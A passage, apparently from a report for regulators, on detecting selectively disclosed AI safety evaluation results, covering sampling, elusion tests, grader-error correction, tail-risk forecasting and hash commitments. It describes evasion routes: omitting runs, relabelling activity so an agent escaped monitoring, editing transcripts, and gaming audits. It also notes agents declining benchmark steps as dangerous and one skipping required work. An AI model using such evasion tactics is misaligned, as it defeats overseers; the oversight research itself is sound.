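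Partial disclosure creates a further problem because readers may not suspect that the missing results are unfavourable. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose either one attribute or two. When they could disclose two, they revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one. The receivers didn't become more suspicious. The single-turn and multi-turn results in the invented case are two such attributes, so a reader who sees only the single-turn results should wonder about the multi-turn ones, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that readers will.

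A duty to disclose everything wouldn't solve this completely. In a second experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time, which benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The researchers suggest that receivers either didn't realise that senders were using complexity strategically or overestimated their ability to cope with it. A developer that had to report the 6.8% could similarly put it deep in a long appendix.

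In these games, the sender mostly decides whether to reveal a fact or how clearly to report it. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to printing eight transcripts out of 2,000. Senders in that experiment picked genuine evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The design separated the effects of selecting evidence from those of concealing it, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

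### When selected results are more informative than random ones

Selection doesn't always harm the reader. Di Tillio and colleagues compared a random sample with an equally large sample of the highest results from a bigger set. In their model, the reader expects the selection and corrects for it. The selected sample can then be better or worse for the reader than the random one, depending on the kind of noise in the data.

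Suppose a model's score on a capability test equals its true ability plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single random score is then typically off by about 10 points. The best of ten scores is about 15 points too high on average, but a reader who knows this can subtract 15. The remaining error is only about 6 points, because the best of ten varies less than a single score. The reader would need to average about three random scores to be as accurate.

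The result reverses if the noise follows an exponential distribution, which produces mostly small errors and occasionally a very large upward one. With the same standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten scores is still off by about 12 points after the correction, so one random score would give the reader a better estimate.

Whether choosing from a larger set helps or hurts the reader depends on the top tail of the noise distribution. Under normal noise, extremely high scores become rare so quickly that the best scores from different sets are close together, whereas under exponential noise the best score is often an outlier. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. For a single reported score, choosing from a larger set always helps the reader if log(−log F(x)) is concave (curves downward) and always hurts if it is convex. In the borderline case, the Gumbel distribution,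 selection shifts every score upward by the same amount on average and leaves the spread unchanged.

Di Tillio and colleagues apply this to exams that let candidates choose their questions. In the French agrégation, which selects teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and pick the one they prefer. An examiner may learn more by letting candidates choose than by assigning a subject, since every candidate is showing their best work.

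The same reasoning supports reporting the best of several capability scores, as long as the developer states the number of runs. A reader who mistakes the best of ten runs for a typical one would overestimate the typical score by 15 points in the first example, and a reader who doesn't know the number of runs can only guess how much to correct for this. In the model, the sender also reports a fixed number of results. Without that limit, the unravelling argument applies again.

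None of this makes the eight refusals informative, because the result relies on scores that vary along a continuous scale, where even the best scores depend on the model's true ability. A transcript in the invented evaluation either contains harmful help or doesn't. The best eight of 2,000 are all clean for both the safer and the riskier model, so no correction can distinguish the two models from those transcripts.

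### Antidepressant trials in journals and at the FDA

It's rarely possible to measure how far selective evidence has misled readers, because the omitted results are unavailable. Medicine is an exception. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug, and specify in advance how they will analyse it. They later submit the results and raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

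*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these records with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
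|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were presented as positive. In the FDA's records, 51% of all trials were positive. Leaving out trials accounts for about half of this gap. If the journals had reported every published trial in line with the FDA's judgment, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 trials whose articles highlighted a favourable result other than the planned main outcome. Nine of those articles omitted the planned outcome altogether.

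Publication also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, an inflation of about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

The bias exaggerated a real effect, since every drug still beat placebo in the full data. It could also have arisen without anyone planning it. Turner and his colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. They may have somewhat overestimated the number of unpublished trials, because they excluded articles that combined several trials. Still, even a careful reader of the journals had little chance of correcting for the bias. Researchers have developed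 many statistical tests for selective reporting, but according to the 2008 paper, none was known to reliably detect it or rule it out.

The antidepressant study compared whole trials and their results, whereas an AI developer can also select single transcripts for a safety submission, which makes selection easier. But EU regulators can demand information about tests that the developer left out, much as the FDA had records of trials that journals didn't publish.

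There is also evidence that selective reporting can decrease. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals reported seven of the other 15 (47%) in line with the FDA's judgment. The follow-up gives that share as 11% for the older drugs, although the counts in the 2008 paper imply 8%.

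Companies left six of the remaining eight trials unpublished. The other two appeared only in a joint article, which used a different method for patients who dropped out and led with a positive combined result. The separate negative results came much later in the article. For the newer drugs, publication inflated the effect size by 0.05, from 0.24 to 0.29, compared with an inflation of 0.10 for the older ones. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation disappeared.

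Between the approvals of the older and newer drugs, medical journals began to require that researchers register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major role, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have improved reporting anyway. The causes are hard to separate because there are only four newer drugs and companies probably follow the same publication strategy for all their trials. Enforcement was also weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

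### What a chosen example can prove

A single genuine transcript in which the model gives harmful help proves that it can do so, no matter how the transcript was found or why the developer chose to show it. Experts can also use the transcript to judge how dangerous the answer was and what in the conversation led to it. A single refusal is less informative because it shows only that the model can refuse, which few people would doubt.

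Chosen examples also set a limit on the failure rate, but it is usually too loose to be useful. If a developer submits eight clean transcripts out of 2,000, the model failed in at most 1,992 of them, or 99.6%. If the eight contain harmful help, the failure rate is at least 0.4%. Neither set is enough to estimate the rate. Eight clean transcripts also can't establish that a new model is safer than the previous one, because both models could probably produce eight refusals.

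Chosen failures can still be strong evidence about the failure rate if the reader knows how many attempts there were. In 2,000 attempts, the safer model from the first calculation would produce about two failures, and the chance of eight or more is only about 0.1%. The riskier model would produce about 200. If a critic shows eight failures from 2,000 attempts, the evidence therefore favors the riskier model by roughly 900 to 1. If the critic needed 20,000 attempts, the eight failures are almost no evidence, since the safer model would almost certainly have produced at least that many too.

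This suggests that a regulator would learn more by asking for the worst transcripts than by asking for "some examples". If it asked for the worst eight of 2,000 and at least one was clean, the model would have failed at most seven times, or 0.35%. In the invented evaluation, all eight would contain harmful help. That would contradict the impression the eight refusals gave, but it wouldn't prove that the model had exceeded its 1% limit. The regulator would need the worst 21 to prove that, because 21 failures in 2,000 is 1.05%. The method works only if the grader caught the failures, the developer ranked them honestly and none of the 2,000 transcripts are missing.

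## How to sample outputs and test whether those shown are typical

A reviewer who wants to know how often a model fails needs transcripts that the developer didn't pick. Getting and using them takes seven steps:

1. Define a failure.
2. List all the transcripts.
3. Decide how many to read.
4. Draw them at random.
5. Score them without knowing how the developer scored them.
6. Estimate the failure rate and its margin of error.
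7. Compare the result with the submission.

In the invented evaluation, reading 150 transcripts would almost certainly reveal the multi-turn failures that the developer left out, but it probably wouldn't be enough to tell whether the model exceeds its 1% limit.

### Defining a failure and listing the transcripts

The reviewer should define a failure before scoring any transcripts, so that the results can't influence the definition. The reviewer also has to decide in advance how to score borderline cases, such as partly harmful answers. If the developer used a narrower definition, the reviewer can score each transcript under both. Otherwise, a gap between the developer's failure rate and the reviewer's might reflect only the difference in definitions.

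A definition shouldn't depend on particular words. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes running agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and getting unexpectedly low scores. In some transcripts, the agents declined key steps as too dangerous. The researchers then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed clear refusals that were worded differently.

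The list of transcripts is the sampling frame. For each transcript, it should give an identifier, the date, the model version, the type of test, the prompt and the developer's score. Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs at this stage, which is sensible for studying how agents behave. A reviewer looking for selective disclosure should keep those runs on the list and mark them, because excluding them can lower the failure rate. A random sample represents only the transcripts on the list, so the reviewer also has to check whether the list is complete.

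### How many transcripts to read

Suppose the model fails in a share p of transcripts and the transcripts are independent. The probability that n random transcripts contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 2%, five transcripts include a failure only about 10% of the time. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs 0.98ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.98, or 149 transcripts. (If there are only 2,000 to draw from, about 143 are enough, because each clean transcript the reviewer removes makes failures slightly more common among the rest.)

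The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a sample of n transcripts contains no failures. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For samples of more than about 30, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Transcripts read | Chance of at least one failure if the true rate is 2% | Upper bound on the rate if none fails |
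|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every failure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives larger numbers for readers who miss some. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts for human readers who catch 80% of problems and about 120 for an AI reader that catches half. The calculation multiplies the failure rate, p, by the reader's sensitivity, which is the share of failures the reader catches. Detecting a 2% failure rate with 95% confidence would take 186 transcripts at 80% sensitivity and 299 at 50%.

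A reviewer needs to read more transcripts to measure a failure rate than to detect a failure. Estimating a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point either way takes about 750 transcripts from a large pool, or about 550 from a pool of 2,000.

Transcripts that share a prompt aren't independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent transcripts. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 150 transcripts come from 15 prompts, ten per prompt, and ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. It's better to draw many prompts and read one attempt at each.

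### What five samples are good for

The EU's Code sets a minimum of five samples per evaluation. Five samples without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so they can't show that a model is safe.

Small random samples are much better at exposing faults that affect many transcripts than faults that affect few. If a tool was broken in half the runs, five random transcripts would include at least one of those runs 97% of the time. One agent in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30% of its attempts, and five random transcripts would have had an 83% chance of including at least one of those attempts.

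Even a single transcript can reveal a bad test. Mohl and colleagues describe a task from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agent was supposed to run three programs and report two labels from the final plot, but it read the labels in the source code and never ran the programs. Experts reading five samples can also check whether the prompts resemble real misuse and whether the grader's scores make sense.

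A failure among the five transcripts can cast doubt on a low published rate. If the true rate were 0.4%, five random transcripts would include a failure only 2% of the time, so a regulator that found one would have good reason to ask for more transcripts. The AI Office can use the table above to justify asking for 150 or 300.

### Sampling each type of test separately

A reviewer who knows that the invented evaluation has two types of test can draw a separate sample from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If the reviewer draws 75 single-turn and 75 multi-turn transcripts, the overall estimate has to weight each failure rate by that type's share of all transcripts:

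overall rate = 0.75 × single-turn rate + 0.25 × multi-turn rate

The weights matter because multi-turn transcripts make up half the sample but only a quarter of all transcripts. Without them, the reviewer's estimate of the rate would average 3.6% instead of 2%.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value. For a simple random sample of 150, it is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 150), or about 1.1 percentage points. For the stratified sample it is

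√(0.75² × 0.004 × 0.996 / 75 + 0.25² × 0.068 × 0.932 / 75),

or about 0.9 points. A simple sample would need about 237 transcripts to do as well.

The gain comes from reading more of the tests where the results vary most. A sample that kept the original three-to-one mix would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, almost the same as a simple sample. The best split is 64 single-turn and 86 multi-turn transcripts, but it's barely better than an equal split, and the reviewer would already need to know the failure rates to calculate it. An equal split is a reasonable default when the reviewer suspects that the smaller group is riskier.

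Stratification also guarantees that the reviewer sees enough of each type. Seventy-five multi-turn transcripts have a 99.5% chance of including at least one failure.

### Drawing the sample and scoring it blind

The reviewer, not the developer, should draw the sample. If the transcripts can't leave the developer's premises, the developer can first give the regulator a numbered list of them. The regulator then chooses a random seed, a starting number that determines the output of a random-number program, and both sides can check which transcripts the program selects. The list should come first because a developer that already knew the seed could arrange the list so that the program picked transcripts that show no problems.

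Dubois and colleagues also recommend strategic samples, such as runs that barely passed, runs that hit an error, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. These samples are more likely to reveal problems, but the reviewer has to keep them out of the estimate or correct for their higher chance of selection.

The scorers shouldn't know the developer's scores or which transcripts the developer printed. The reviewer can mix the eight printed refusals into the sample, remove the labels, and exclude those eight from the estimate afterwards. Mohl and colleagues let their human reviewers see the AI reader's output while grading the final test set. That probably saved time, but it may have made the humans more likely to agree with the AI.

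Two people should score at least part of the sample independently, since a large disagreement suggests that the definition of failure is unclear.

### Comparing the sample with the submission

Suppose the reviewer finds no failures in the 75 single-turn transcripts and five in the 75 multi-turn ones. The multi-turn failure rate is 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 15%, and the weighted overall rate is 1.7%.

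The only failure rate the developer published was 0.4%. If multi-turn tests also failed at that rate, the chance of finding five or more failures in 75 would be about 1 in 70,000. So neither the published rate nor the eight refusals represent the multi-turn tests.

This sample doesn't prove that the model exceeds its limit, because the 1.7% estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true rate could be below 1%. The simplest next step is to read the other 425 multi-turn transcripts. All 500 contain 34 failures, which is 1.7% of the 2,000 transcripts, so the model exceeds its limit even if no single-turn test failed.

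### Testing a claim that examples are random

When a developer states that it drew its examples at random, the reviewer can test this by estimating how likely a random draw would be to produce those examples.

If the developer's scores imply a failure rate of 10%, the probability that 100 randomly chosen outputs contain no failures is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. So if 100 supposedly random outputs contain none, either they aren't a random sample of the scored transcripts or the scores are wrong.

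The test has little power when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, 100 random outputs have about a 13% chance of containing no failures, so a set with no failures isn't strong evidence of selection. A developer could remove the two failures expected in such a sample, and the reviewer couldn't reliably tell from the failure count alone.

More common features give a better test. A quarter of the transcripts in the invented evaluation are multi-turn, so a random sample of 100 should include about 25. The chance of it including ten or fewer is about 0.014%. The reviewer can make the same comparison for transcript length, test date and type of prompt, all of which should be on the list. Someone who selects outputs for their clean results will often skew one of these features without noticing.

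A reviewer who checks 20 features should expect about one to look odd at the 5% level by chance, even if the sample is random, so it's better to choose a few features in advance and require strong evidence. A sample may also fail the test for an innocent reason, such as the developer drawing it randomly from one day's runs and describing it too broadly. Passing doesn't prove that the sample is random, since a careful developer could match the tested features and still leave out every failure.

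### The elusion test from legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit searches its own files and hands over the documents it considers relevant. The other side can't see what the search missed. An elusion test estimates how much it missed by checking a random sample of the null set, which is all the documents the first side didn't hand over. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant.

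In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decided whether to require such a test after a keyword search. The drug company objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. The court found the test reasonable and proportionate, with a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the figure 2,399 among lawyers who do this work.

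A low elusion rate (the share of the null set that is relevant) can still mean that many relevant documents were missed. Favro ruled on a patent dispute, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, as the court's special master. Deal Genius had produced 54 documents, then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 in its null set and found two relevant ones. That elusion rate of 0.08% implies about 490 missed documents across the null set, but with only two relevant documents in the sample, the true number could be between about 60 and 1,800. One extra search then turned up 28 more documents, all relevant. Favro ordered the company to review the results of another search and had doubts about how it had carried out the test.

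For a safety submission, the null set is every transcript the developer didn't show. In the invented evaluation, the developer printed eight transcripts and left out 1,992, including all 40 failures, so the elusion rate is 2%.

The test is also useful when a developer claims to have submitted all its failures. Suppose it submits the 40 it found, and the reviewer reads 300 of the other 1,960 transcripts and finds no more. The elusion rate is then probably below 1%, but about 20 failures could remain, so the developer may have found only 40 of 60, or 67%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that a small sample with no relevant documents can misleadingly suggest that a search found everything. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises experts who imply that the sample's margin of error also applies to the share of relevant documents found.

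In lawsuits, the side that did the search usually reads the null-set sample as well. A regulator shouldn't let the developer do the same, because a developer that defined harmful help too narrowly the first time would probably miss the same failures again.

### Correcting for scorer error

A sample can be perfectly random and still give the wrong failure rate if the scorer makes mistakes. Let s be the scorer's sensitivity, e the share of safe transcripts it wrongly flags, and p the true failure rate. The share of transcripts it flags is then, on average,

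f = s × p + e × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (f − e) / (s − e).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for failure rates.

Suppose an AI grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe transcripts. In the invented evaluation, it would flag 36 of the 40 failures and about 20 of the 1,960 safe transcripts, for a total of 56 flags, or 2.8% of the 2,000 transcripts. The correction gives (0.028 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which is about 2%.

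This grader misses 10% of failures but still overstates the failure rate, because safe transcripts far outnumber failures and it wrongly flags some of them. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For this grader, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it's above that. A developer could therefore be right to object that its grader's raw figure overstates the model's failure rate.

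The correction adds uncertainty because the reviewer must estimate s and e by comparing the grader with human experts. If the experts check 40 failures and 300 safe transcripts, the margin of error on the 2% grows from about 0.6 points to about 1.5. Around two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so checking 1,000 safe transcripts instead of 300 would reduce the margin to about 1.1 points. In this case, most of the experts' time is better spent on safe transcripts, even though reviewers naturally want to spend it on failures.

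A poor grader can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected result becomes unstable when s − e is small. If a grader catches 17% of problems (s) and wrongly flags 8% of clean transcripts (e), s − e is 0.09, and the correction multiplies any error in the flagged share by about 11.

The correction also depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rate on all outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to classify 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of 82 scientific papers. It estimated the model's error rates from only 164 pairs and assumed that they held for the rest. Its confidence intervals account for the limited number of checked pairs and, by resampling whole papers, for the similarity of pairs from the same paper. But they can't account for error rates that differ between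 the checked pairs and the rest. In a safety evaluation, a grader may well miss more failures in long conversations than in short ones, so the reviewer should measure its error rate separately for each.

### Using AI models to read transcripts

Agents can produce transcripts that nobody has time to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analyse one run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. It produced about 13 million tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) and started 79 sub-agents, which did most of the work. A reviewer of such runs has to use AI readers for at least part of the job.

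Using an AI model to judge outputs gives the reviewer some of the same freedom to select results that the developer had. Pilditch and colleagues list the choices involved, which include the model, its instructions, the unit it judges and the statistics applied to its judgments. A reviewer could try several AI models and report only the most alarming result. Reviewers can prevent this by fixing these choices before they see any failure rates.

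*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) used a single AI reader for every model it compared, so that measurements were on the same scale. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to give its answers in a valid format, and the researchers eventually chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it classified transcripts better. Better classification is a good reason to switch readers, provided the researchers judged it against known answers and not by whether they liked the results.

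Two AI readers that agree may be making the same mistake. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't establish that a judgment is correct, which usually requires comparison with a human expert. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) needed labels for 17,930 turns of conversation. Two people first labelled 200 turns, and the study then tested four AI models on the items where both people agreed. One model failed on two rare labels, which both required judging whether an idea came from the person or from the AI agent. An average over all labels can hide this weakness, so a safety reviewer should test an AI reader separately on rare failures. Dropping the items on which the people disagreed probably made the test easier than the real task.

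Mohl and colleagues compared two AI readers with human graders on four kinds of flaw in benchmarks.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: flaws caught | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flaws caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Task easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

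Neither reader was reliably better, and some of these figures are very uncertain. The 74% for broken tools, for instance, has a confidence interval of 42% to 100%. The researchers hadn't tried to maximise performance, and harmful help may be easier to recognise than a flawed benchmark. Still, a reviewer who assumed an AI reader catches nearly everything would often be wrong. Counting a transcript as flagged if either reader flagged it caught more flaws in most cases, but also raised more false alarms.

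Measuring sensitivity well takes about 100 confirmed failures, according to Mohl and colleagues. Finding that many would mean screening about 1,000 transcripts at a failure rate of 10%, or 5,000 at a rate of 2%, which is more than the invented evaluation contains.

They made better use of their graders' time by reading flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates and weighting the results. A reviewer could do the same with the grader from the previous example, which flagged 56 of the 2,000 transcripts. Experts read all 56 and confirm 36 failures. They also read a random 300 of the 1,944 unflagged transcripts and count each failure they find there as about 6.5 (1,944 / 300). The estimate is 42.5 failures (2.1%) if they find one, and 36 (1.8%) if they find none. This method doesn't rely on an error rate from another set of transcripts, but finding a single failure that the grader missed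 noticeably changes the estimate.

Pilditch and colleagues advise keeping the source transcripts, the choice of runs, the instructions, the settings, any custom code, the stored results and, where available, the software and model versions. Others can then check the analysis, even if rerunning the AI reader would produce slightly different labels.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even 2,000 clean transcripts would rule out only failure rates above about 0.15%. At that rate, a million conversations a day would produce 1,500 failures.

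Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. Most of them work at Anthropic. They start from the fact that a prompt which produces a refusal once may still produce harmful help occasionally. They call the chance that it does so its elicitation probability. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and users try each once, the chance of at least one failure is

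1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the probabilities are equal, this is the same as the formula for detecting a failure. In practice, a few unusually effective prompts often account for much of the risk, and a small test probably doesn't include them.

The researchers therefore extrapolate from the ten most effective prompts in the test, using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. If the probabilities follow the expected pattern, −log p for the most effective prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

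Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best of 100 prompts elicits a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 does so 0.5% of the time. The values of −log p are 9.2 and 5.3, a ratio of about 0.575. The method applies the same ratio to each further tenfold increase in prompts. It would predict 3.0 for the best of 10,000, or a success rate of about 5%, and 1.75 for the best of 100,000, or about 17%. A developer could test 1,000 prompts, get no harmful answers, and still have reason to worry.

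When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That's impressive for such a long extrapolation, but too rough for deciding whether a model meets a 1% limit. Forecasts of the most effective prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to refusals. It's also sensitive to chance because the forecast depends on ten prompts. In most experiments, the researchers measured a stand-in for harmful help, such as the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence about making chlorine gas.

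In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticise such hand-made proxies and instead use an AI judge to measure harmful answers. They gave five small public models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safeguards, and collected 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in a single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
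|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try but not after 10,000. But the last column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave any.

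Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers at that rate.

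They also found that harmless-looking rewording can change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is little evidence about others. Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal activity and exact output probabilities, so a regulator that can only send prompts would have to get that access or ask the developer to run the calculation.

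## How to check that the records are complete

If the developer in the invented evaluation leaves its 500 multi-turn transcripts off the list that the sample comes from, a reviewer who reads all the other 1,500 will find six failures and confirm the misleading figure of 0.4%. To detect the omission, the reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the list.

There are several ways to get some assurance that the records are complete. The easiest is to look at a computing log, and the most intrusive is to place outsiders in the developer's offices for weeks. None of them proves that the developer recorded every run, but each makes it harder to leave a run out without telling a lie that someone could later expose.

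### Matching transcripts to computing logs and plans

Every test uses computing power, which companies usually track for reasons unrelated to safety, such as billing. A reviewer can ask for a log of every test conversation during the evaluation period, including the time, model version and length of each, and compare it with the list of transcripts. In the invented case, the log would contain 2,000 conversations and the list 1,500, so the developer would have to explain why 500 were missing from the list.

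If both records use the same identifiers, a program can compare them in full. If a reviewer has to match them by hand, a sample from the log is enough to find a large gap. If a quarter of the transcripts are missing, the chance that 20 random log entries all have a match is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Small gaps are harder to find this way. If only the 40 failures were missing, 100 random entries would all match about 13% of the time. The reviewer has to start from the log, because starting from the list of transcripts shows only that the listed ones are genuine.

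A developer can defeat this check by running a test under another project's name or on a system that keeps poor logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR found developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. It also describes a flaw METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so it was much less likely to be monitored. A log that relies on labels to identify where activity came from can be incomplete even if nobody meant it to be.

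The evaluation plan is the other record to compare with the list. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) discusses a similar problem, in which a developer searches through many models and documents only the one that suits it. Auditors can miss this even if they have the code and training data, because the chosen model is genuine and retraining it gives the same result. The paper suggests that registering a plan in advance, combined with code and data audits, could confirm that the model came from the planned search. Selected test runs raise the same difficulty, since nothing in a genuine run reveals the runs that the developer left out.

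### Public random numbers and hashes

If the developer worries that the regulator will choose a random seed that selects the worst-looking transcripts, the two can agree to use a public random number, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the developer submits its list. This takes almost no effort and proves that neither side chose the sample. But the developer could still edit a selected transcript before handing it over.

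A regulator can use a cryptographic hash to detect changes to a transcript. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. With a good function, it's practically impossible to find a second file with the same code. The developer could send the regulator a hash of every transcript, but with a hash tree it can commit to all of them using a single code.

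Suppose there are four transcripts, T1 to T4, and H is the hash function.

1. The developer hashes each transcript, which gives h1 = H(T1), h2 = H(T2), h3 = H(T3) and h4 = H(T4).
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives a = H(h1, h2) and b = H(h3, h4).
3. It hashes those two results together to get the root, r = H(a, b), and gives the regulator r and the number of transcripts.
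4. The random draw picks T3. The developer hands over T3, h4 and a.
5. The regulator calculates h3 from T3, then b from h3 and h4, then the root from a and b, and compares the result with r.

If the developer had replaced a harmful answer in T3 with a refusal after step 3, h3 would be different, and so would b and the root. The regulator can check for this change without seeing the other three transcripts. For 2,000 transcripts, the developer has to supply only 11 hashes with each one, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The developer should also add a random string to each transcript before hashing it. Otherwise someone who received h4 could hash a few common refusals and see whether one matched.

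Hashing 2,000 transcripts takes very little computing time, so that isn't a good reason to refuse. A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the commitment, but it doesn't show that the developer recorded every run. If the developer builds its tree from only the 1,500 single-turn transcripts, every check will still succeed. It could also edit the transcripts before hashing them, or prepare several trees and submit the one it prefers.

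Earlier commitments make this harder. The developer could commit to its numbered list of 2,000 prompts before testing, then send a new root every night while the tests run. The regulator would expect a result for every prompt, and the developer would have at most a day to edit a transcript unnoticed. The developer could still try the prompts in secret before committing to the list and drop the ones that produce unfavorable results.

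### Audits in which the company can adapt its answers

Hashes protect answers a company has already given, but a company that knows it's being audited may change its behaviour before it answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public database that regulators can search for fraudulent advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look cleaner than it was.

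Researchers have mostly studied this problem in audits for discrimination, where the auditor compares how often a model makes a favourable decision for two groups. Godinot and colleagues show that a company can cheat such an audit by changing very few answers. If the auditor sends 400 questions, 200 about each group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points. A company whose gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit can therefore pass by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the questions, and the company can't tell which five, the auditor has only about a 2.5% chance of catching a changed answer. With 50 such questions, the chance is about 22%.

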